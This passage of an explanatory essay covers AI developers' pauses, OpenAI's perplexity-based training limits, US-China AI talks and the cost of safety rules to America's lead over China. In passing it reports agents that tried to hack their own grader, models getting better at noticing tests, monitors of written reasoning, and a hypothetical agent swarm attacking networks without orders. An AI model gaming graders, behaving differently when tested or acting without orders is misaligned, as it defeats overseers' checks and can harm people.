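The evaluators could settle most of this. Anthropic says it has begun working with some, and with an employee's access they could presumably look at training records and ask staff about their work. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf objects that bank supervisors matter only because the government can impose serious penalties. Anthropic's evaluators have no such power behind them, so they might be able to tell the public that the company had started training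 early, but they could not stop it.

### How far one company can go alone

If Anthropic's account is true, competition did not prevent it from slowing down a little. Its safety policy, which it had loosened in February, did not require it to. OpenAI says it slowed down too. Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that the company had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI". The Hugging Face incident may have left OpenAI little choice.

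But six weeks is much shorter than the year or two Amodei thinks the work needs. Nothing that happened in the autumn shows that a company could wait that long alone and still be among the leaders. In the earlier payoff example, a company that is careful alone always ends up worse off. Real companies can choose smaller amounts of care, and Anthropic chose a wait shorter than the usual gap between it and its rivals.

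One LessWrong commenter, Roger Dearnaley, defended this policy with rough numbers. Suppose a company thinks AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if it gets there first, and a 60% chance if someone else does. Stopping alone would then make a disaster more likely. The argument is valid, but it depends on the company being right that it is safer than its rivals, who can believe the same about themselves. If each developer assumes the others are more reckless, none of them stops.

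Mowshowitz objects to the argument on different grounds. Amodei says that Anthropic improves the industry by leading it, because competitors copy its safety practices to recruit staff. Amodei admits that leading also speeds up the whole field, and that competitors still copy Anthropic to some extent when it is behind. Mowshowitz concludes that the company could have much of this influence from second place. If he is right, Anthropic has more freedom to slow down than it claims.

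### OpenAI's proposal for common limits

Altman and Brockman wanted developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The two men said they would rather never build superintelligence, AI far beyond human abilities, than give up human control.

Their suggested measure, perplexity, came from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had proposed it on November 22. It describes how well a model predicts the next fragment of a text. It is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between, so a lower score is better. Researchers usually report its logarithm, called the loss. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) gives the first two losses below, and *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim,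 2026) quotes Pachocki's forecast of the third. The last column assumes natural logarithms.

| Stage | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 |
| Models begin to solve open mathematical problems | 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 |

Because this measure improves smoothly, developers could see a limit coming even if they did not know what a model would be able to do at that point. Pachocki also expects that current ways of checking a model's alignment will work less well as the loss falls, and that models will get better at noticing when someone is testing them. He wants developers to stop at the first limit until they have better checks, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

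Davidmanheim points out a problem with comparing companies' models by their loss per token. Models split text into fragments called tokens, and Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 100. If one splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.77. On OpenAI's scale, that difference is nearly as large as the one between GPT-3.5 and a model that solves open problems. Anthropic would therefore reach any fixed limit on loss per token sooner, even if its models were no better.

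On December 4, Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, published the company's own loss figures and offered to work with OpenAI on measurement. But he noted that each company tests its models on its own private code, so the scores are not comparable. His stronger objection was that perplexity measures only pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have about the same loss, 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capability. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning, a later training stage that rewards a model for high-scoring outputs, to make o1 better at reasoning.

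Kaplan argued that capping pretraining alone would lead developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he said "may be a more dangerous path". One possible reason is that a model trained on rewards may learn to pursue a high score instead of doing the task, as the agents that tried to hack their own grader suggest. Anthropic has an interest in rejecting a measure that would make it stop first, but the figures for GPT-4o and o1 are a good reason for anyone to reject a limit based on perplexity alone. Pachocki also allowed for "other measurements", however.

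The Rupture Brief notes that neither of OpenAI's essays names an outsider to check the scores, whereas Kaplan suggests evaluators inside the companies. Without someone to check, a company near the limit could choose easier test code or report nothing. An agreement between American developers would also leave out Chinese developers unless their government joined.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

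The US and Chinese governments started talking about AI that autumn. On September 20, Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. He kept chip export controls out of the discussion, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to the system when they met at the White House later that month. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

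In November Bessent described a broader dialogue that the two presidents would take up at a summit in Shenzhen. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the governments planned to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". The plan included no commitment to slow down, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), and Bessent warned that the two countries' interests "will not always coincide".

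An alert system could matter a great deal in an emergency. If a swarm of American agents attacked Chinese networks without orders, U.S. officials could tell Beijing that it was an accident before Beijing treated it as an act of war. But the system would not slow developers in either country. The exchange of testing methods is closer to what Amodei wants, because the two governments could not enforce a limit on AI models without first agreeing on how to measure them. By early December, even OpenAI and Anthropic, which are both in San Francisco and say they want limits, had not agreed on how to measure models.

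## Whether safety rules would cost the United States its lead

How much a safety rule would set the United States back in a race with China depends on how large the American lead is, what China is trying to win and how long the rule delays developers. On most broad tests in 2026, the best Chinese models were three to eight months behind the best American ones. Laws like California's SB 53 would probably shorten that lead by a few days. A compulsory wait before release could shorten it by a month or more, and some kinds of wait would shorten it by that much again with every new model.

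### How far behind Chinese models are

To measure the lead, most evaluators test a new Chinese model, then look up when an American model first did as well. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into one index. CAISI (2026), the US government's testing centre, runs its own tests and keeps some of them secret. It examined DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April and used a similar method on a model from Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only skill at cyberattacks. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, uses an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis to compare closed models with open ones, the best of which is Chinese.

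| Source | Chinese models tested | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | The best at each point since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 6 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyberattacks only | 4 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 3, 2026 | 93 days |

The last figure depends on the day it is measured. When Moonshot, a Beijing company, published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, the model was 64 days behind. The gap has grown by a day every day since, and it will keep growing until someone publishes a better open model. Measuring the gap only on launch days therefore makes it look smaller than it usually is.

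The trend is also unclear. China has been catching up on cyberattacks, where UK AISI's gap was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and is now smaller. But Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November that the gap could grow to nine months, partly because of export controls.

### Why the measures disagree

The tests DeepSeek chose put V4 Pro about two months behind the best American models, while CAISI put it eight months behind. The two sets of results overlap on well-known tests, which can't show much of a lead because nearly every good model now gets nearly everything right. On one set of competition mathematics problems, V4 Pro scored 97% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%. But on PortBench, a secret test in which models rewrite programs in a different programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

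A developer can choose tests that flatter its model, and published questions can end up in the training data. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results. It could still be biased, because it is part of a government that often says America is winning. But the British institute's results for cyberattacks are fairly close to CAISI's.

Some sources give the gap as a percentage, which makes it look tiny. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-run China Daily, put it at about 3% in October and called that the lowest on record. *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S*, from ciw.news, reports a gap of 2.7% in March on the Arena ranking, where users choose between pairs of answers. Claude Opus 4.6 was rated 1,503 and the best Chinese model 1,464.

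The percentage means very little, because the zero point of such a rating is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, no model would be any better or worse, but the gap would fall from 2.7% to 1.6%. The useful figure is the 39-point difference, which means that users would prefer Opus about 56% of the time. On a similar scale used by CAISI, Opus 4.6 led DeepSeek V4 Pro by 199 points, which gives Opus about three times DeepSeek's odds of solving a given task. The two comparisons use different Chinese models, but the gaps probably differ mainly because Arena users vote on answers to everyday questions, which many models handle well, while CAISI sets difficult tasks.

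The result can also change with the kind of task. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported in July that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had beaten the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI at building the visible parts of websites. Days later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model "significantly below" the latest frontier models at cyberattacks. The website result is more relevant to concerns about lost sales, and the cyberattack result to concerns about war.

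All these comparisons leave out models that companies have not released to the public. CAISI tested one of these, Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The model scored 57% on a test of writing working attacks on a web browser's code, against 41% for GPT-5.5 and 21% for GLM-5.2. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too, but nobody outside those companies knows how good they are.

The gap could also shrink. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that the length of task an open model can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models, and that open models are about 4.4 months behind. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. Mozilla campaigns for open software, which may bias its estimates, and short trends in AI often don't last. Epoch AI finds a similar gap, averaging four months since January 2026.

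### Computing power and adoption

America's lead in computing power is much larger. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025), the blogger Scott Alexander wrote that the United States had about ten times as much computing power as China. He also cited a projection by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that America would add 31 times as much as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, and ten times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. Washington has since allowed some sales of better chips to China, so the ratio may be lower.

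Alexander thinks a tenfold advantage in computing power is worth a lead of one to two years. But Chinese models are only three to eight months behind, so either computing power matters less than he thinks or Chinese developers are making up for the shortage. They may use their chips more efficiently, learn from what American companies publish, or copy American models.

It is hard to say whether China or the United States leads in AI adoption. China's official internet survey counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, or about 37% of the population. Microsoft estimated that about 16% of working-age people in China and 28% in the United States used it in the second half of that year, but Microsoft relies partly on data from its own software, which probably covers China less well. China is well ahead in factory equipment. It installed more than half of the world's new industrial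 robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics, although most such robots use little AI.

American companies also use Chinese models. R. David Edelman, a former White House official, says in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) that some do so quietly and uneasily, because a Chinese model can cost 5% as much as an American one and their tasks don't need the most capable model. A rule that delayed America's most capable models would do little to change that choice, which depends mostly on price.

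### What China wants from AI

China's government has mostly set targets for using AI. In August 2025 the State Council published its AI+ Initiative, a plan to bring AI into science, industry, consumer products, public services and government. The Council wants AI agents and similar products to reach more than 70% of their potential use by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The Communist Party's proposals for the 2026–2030 five-year plan repeated the policy, and neither document makes AGI the goal.

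Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, says on the same Brookings podcast that China is "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled". He means that its leaders think AI will transform the economy, as computers and the internet did, but do not organise policy around building a machine that can do everything. The spending fits his view. Chan expects American companies to spend a trillion dollars or more on data centres and other computing infrastructure in 2027. Alibaba, one of China's biggest spenders, promised in early 2025 to invest about $53 billion over three years. Part of the difference is due to export controls, which prevent Chinese companies from legally buying all the chips they want.

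Alexander calls China's strategy "fast follow". China accepts being a year or two behind on models for about a decade while it works on its own chips, and tries to win by putting slightly worse AI into factories, drones and offices sooner. He argues that a government expecting superintelligence soon would not be so relaxed about coming second. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* also concludes that China does not yet seem set on racing for superintelligence. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, goes further in Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race*, arguing that neither country can achieve true dominance in technology.

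Some Chinese companies do want to reach the frontier. Alexander makes an exception for Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, presented a plan for reaching superintelligence in September 2025. Investors are willing to pay for such ambitions. According to CAISI, Z.ai was worth $7 billion when it went public in January 2026 and $65 billion that July, about 600 times its 2025 revenue.

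Many American officials think the contest is for dominance. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI first. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum has said the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". Their best argument is that intentions can change faster than capabilities. If Chinese leaders came to believe that superintelligence was near, they could direct money, electricity and talent to one or two companies, which would already be only months behind.

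Edelman thinks the idea of an AI race is more deeply rooted in China's politics and economy than in America's, though he agrees that it oversimplifies matters and that people in Washington often use it as a justification after the fact. The race he sees in China is mainly about industrial self-reliance and adoption. A rule about testing frontier models would hardly affect America's position in that race, but a law that made hospitals and factories afraid to use AI might.

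### China's own rules

Chinese developers already work under binding rules, some of which delay their launches. Since 2022, companies have had to register algorithms that can influence public opinion. Since August 2023, they have also needed a security assessment before offering a generative AI service to the public. By the end of 2024, the internet regulator had registered 302 such services. Since September 2025, companies have had to label AI-generated content.

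Under a 2024 technical standard for the assessment, a developer must reject any source of training data if more than 5% of a sample is illegal or harmful, including material that undermines state power or socialist values. It must also write at least 500 questions that the model ought to refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them.

Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie in March 2023 but could not open it to the general public until August 31, after the regulator had approved it. The wait lasted more than five months, though Baidu was also improving the product during that time and the rules were new. In 2024 an employee of another developer told the Financial Times that its model had failed its first review for unclear reasons and that the process took months.

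China's rules make AI companies wait for approval before offering services to the Chinese public, and no American law on frontier models has imposed a similar wait. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still caught up with most of their American competitors under the Chinese rules. One reason may be that the rules exempt research, so a company can train its next model while it waits for approval.

The Chinese rules mostly concern political content, so they are poor evidence of how much strict rules on catastrophic risks would burden developers. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions far more often than American models did and never refused any of ten tasks that required it to develop a cyberattack. Chinese developers have to spend money on censorship, but they are free to spend less on some of the safeguards that American companies have built voluntarily.

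Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment argued in 2025 that Beijing relaxes its control of AI when it feels behind or worries about the economy, and tightens control when it feels confident. If they are right, Beijing may regulate more strictly as China catches up, and an American rush may encourage it to regulate less strictly.

### What the rules cost in money

Alexander has tried to estimate what American safety laws would do to the lead. He had in mind California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a similar proposal for a federal law. His estimate in Astral Codex Ten has four steps:

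1. Two nonprofit organisations that test frontier models, METR and Apollo Research, have budgets that he puts at $5 million and $15 million a year. He allows $25 million for a large company to do the same work.
2. He expected GPT-6 to cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train, so the testing would add at most a thousandth.
3. People at AI companies told him that staff time, complexity and delay would raise the figure to about 1% of training costs.
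4. He adds another 1% for rules that campaigners might ask for next, such as outside audits and chips that report their location.

If training costs rise by 2%, a company with ten times China's computing power can train a model about 9.8 times as large as China's best. Alexander doesn't convert this loss into time, but we can do so using his assumption that a tenfold advantage gives a lead of one to two years. If each equal percentage increase in computing power adds the same amount of time to the lead, the 2% rise in costs shortens it by three to six days.

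The estimate is rough, because the budgets of two nonprofits are a weak guide to what OpenAI would spend, and his contacts in the industry gave him an impression rather than financial accounts. He also considers a case in which his estimate is ten times too low and there are ten such rules. The rules would then double the cost of training, which by the same conversion would set the United States back four to seven months, most or all of its present lead in models. His conclusion would therefore hold if either of these conditions were true, but not if both were.

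Its bigger weakness is that it measures the burden of safety rules mainly in computing power. A rule could cost companies almost no money but still make them wait 90 days. Alexander's 1% includes some delay, but the laws he considered required no waiting period, and the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act go well beyond those laws.

In 2021 the European Commission estimated that a typical high-risk system under the EU's AI Act, such as software for sorting job applicants, would cost about €170,000 to develop. Compliance would add €6,000 to €7,000, and verifying compliance another €3,000 to €7,500, a total of 5–9%. The study behind these figures put the cost at 17% for a company with none of the required practices in place. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally opposes such rules, used that study to predict that the act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years. Researchers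 who had worked on the study replied that the prediction applied the worst case far too widely.

All these figures are for high-risk uses of AI, where each product is fairly cheap and paperwork is a noticeable share of the cost. For a frontier model that costs billions of dollars, the same paperwork would be a tiny share. That supports Alexander's view that laws on how AI is used, such as Colorado's law on discrimination, are more likely to hold the country back than laws on frontier models.

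### What a wait does to the lead

Before Kimi K3 appeared, American officials and executives commonly put the lead at 6 to 12 months, according to Axios, and Amodei still used that range in November. The table shows how much of the lead three delays would use up: the 12 days GPT-5.6 was delayed, the 30 days in the signed executive order, and the 90 days in its draft.

| American lead | 12-day wait | 30-day wait | 90-day wait |
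|---|---|---|---|
| 93 days | 13% | 32% | 97% |
| 6 months | 7% | 16% | 49% |
| 8 months | 5% | 12% | 37% |
| 12 months | 3% | 8% | 25% |

People who oppose a long compulsory review have a point. If the lead is three months, a 90-day wait before each release would leave China level with what the American public can use. A law that required approval but gave the regulator no deadline could delay releases even longer. The 30-day wait leaves at least two thirds of the lead in every row.

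Whether the loss happens once or keeps growing depends on what a company is allowed to do while it waits. For example, a developer might finish a new model every four months and then have to wait a month. The numbers below are the months in which its models would come out.

| | First model | Second model | Third model | Sixth model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No wait | 4 | 8 | 12 | 24 |
| Work on the next model continues during the wait | 5 | 9 | 13 | 25 |
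| Work on the next model stops during the wait | 5 | 10 | 15 | 30 |

Rules on release belong in the second row, where the developer is always one month late. A rule that forbids a company to start training until it has passed a review belongs in the third, where the developer loses another month with each model. By the sixth model, it has lost a six-month lead, provided that the rival is not slowing down.

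Rules on internal use fall in between, because a company that is barred from using its newest model does its research more slowly. Suppose that model lets researchers do in 50 days what takes 60 with the old one. A 60-day wait, about the minimum Amodei wants the law to require, then sets research back about ten days per model, or a month a year for this developer. If new models speed up research by much more than that, the delay grows, but so does the danger that the wait is meant to reduce.

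China's progress depends to some extent on when American models are released, which the percentages do not take into account. A Chinese developer can learn from an American model only after its release, by studying what it can do or by training on its answers. If the release is delayed by 30 days, some of China's progress is delayed too, so the lead shrinks by less than 30 days. The U.S. government could also use the model during the review, so delaying the public release need not delay its use by the armed forces or the intelligence agencies.

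### Theft and distillation

Some safety rules could lengthen the lead. If Chinese spies copy the weights of a US company's best model, China gains in a day what would otherwise take months. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* mentions analysts who think espionage could make any country's advantage short-lived. Alexander points out that SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights, and that few people outside the safety movement had pushed for such rules.

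Suppose the US lead is eight months and a theft would erase it. A rule that delays US companies by 30 days, or 12% of the lead, would protect the lead on balance if it lowered the chance of a theft by more than 12 percentage points. The real threshold is higher because a stolen model goes out of date when the company releases a better one. SB 53 causes a delay of a few days at most, so even a small reduction in the chance of theft would justify it, but requiring companies to describe their security may not improve it much.

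Distillation is slower than stealing a model's weights and harder to stop. A developer sends a rival's stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. The developer never gets the weights, and its model can learn only from the questions the rival's model answers.

In 2026 this became a dispute between the two governments. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's technology. It also suggests that Kimi K3's weak results at cyberattacks support the accusation, which would make sense because American companies block many such requests, leaving less to copy. But a shortage of computing power or a decision to concentrate on other skills could also explain those results. Chinese officials have defended distillation as a standard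 technique, according to Reuters. American developers also use it, at least on their own models.

How much of China's progress comes from distillation matters a great deal for the race argument. If most of it does, checking who uses American models would protect the lead better than releasing models faster, and each new American model also helps China. If distillation is only one of several factors, limiting it would slow Chinese developers a little and burden honest customers, who would have to prove who they are.

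Alexander mentions two more ways safety rules could help. Chips that report their location would make smuggling harder and also help enforce any future agreement to slow down. And a small rule that prevents a disaster may spare the industry heavier regulation, because governments tend to overreact after a catastrophe.

### Talent and incumbents

Rules could also drive researchers away from the country. The clearest recent example is the export controls that cut off Anthropic's foreign employees in June 2026. Such a rule gives talented people from abroad a reason to work elsewhere. SB 53 and the RAISE Act contain nothing similar. Some researchers quit because they think their company is being reckless, as Jacob Coxon did, so stricter rules might persuade a few to stay.

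Fixed costs are a more general problem, because they favour companies that are already large. Alexander's $25 million for testing is 0.1% of a $25 billion training run but 10% of a $250 million one. If new ideas tend to come from small companies, a country that makes their models 10% more expensive could lose more of its lead than one would expect from the total cost. SB 53 and the RAISE Act largely avoid this through their revenue threshold. A licensing system without such a threshold would be much harder on newcomers.

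### Europe's postponement

The European Union has already put off part of its AI Act, partly because of worries about competitiveness. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and the French AI developer Mistral, asked the Commission to "stop the clock" for two years. The Commission proposed a shorter postponement that November. Its main practical argument was that companies needed technical standards to comply, and these were not yet ready.

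The postponement concerns duties for high-risk uses of AI such as hiring, credit and education. The Commission proposed delaying them from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and delaying the duties for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2028. It left in place the duties on developers of general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025. These include assessing and reducing serious risks from the most capable models, and are the closest European equivalent to SB 53. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral had signed a code of practice that explains how to meet these duties.

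Europe therefore delayed rules on how people use AI and kept its rules on frontier models. This is roughly the policy that Alexander's argument supports, and the reverse of what the American preemption bills of 2026 would have done.

Europe, which critics often cite as a warning of what regulation does to an AI industry, was already far behind when the EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Stanford University's AI Index counted 40 notable models from the United States that year, 15 from China and three from Europe. The act's duties on model developers did not apply until a year later, so they can't have caused the gap. Europe also has less venture capital, more expensive electricity and a market split among many languages and national laws.

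This does not rule out harm from European regulation in general, because the EU's strict privacy law has applied since 2018, and companies may have gone elsewhere when they saw the AI Act coming. But China caught up under binding rules of its own. The postponement will not settle the question either. If European companies do better in 2027, the improvement should appear first in how many of them use AI in hiring or lending, because the EU delayed the rules for those uses.
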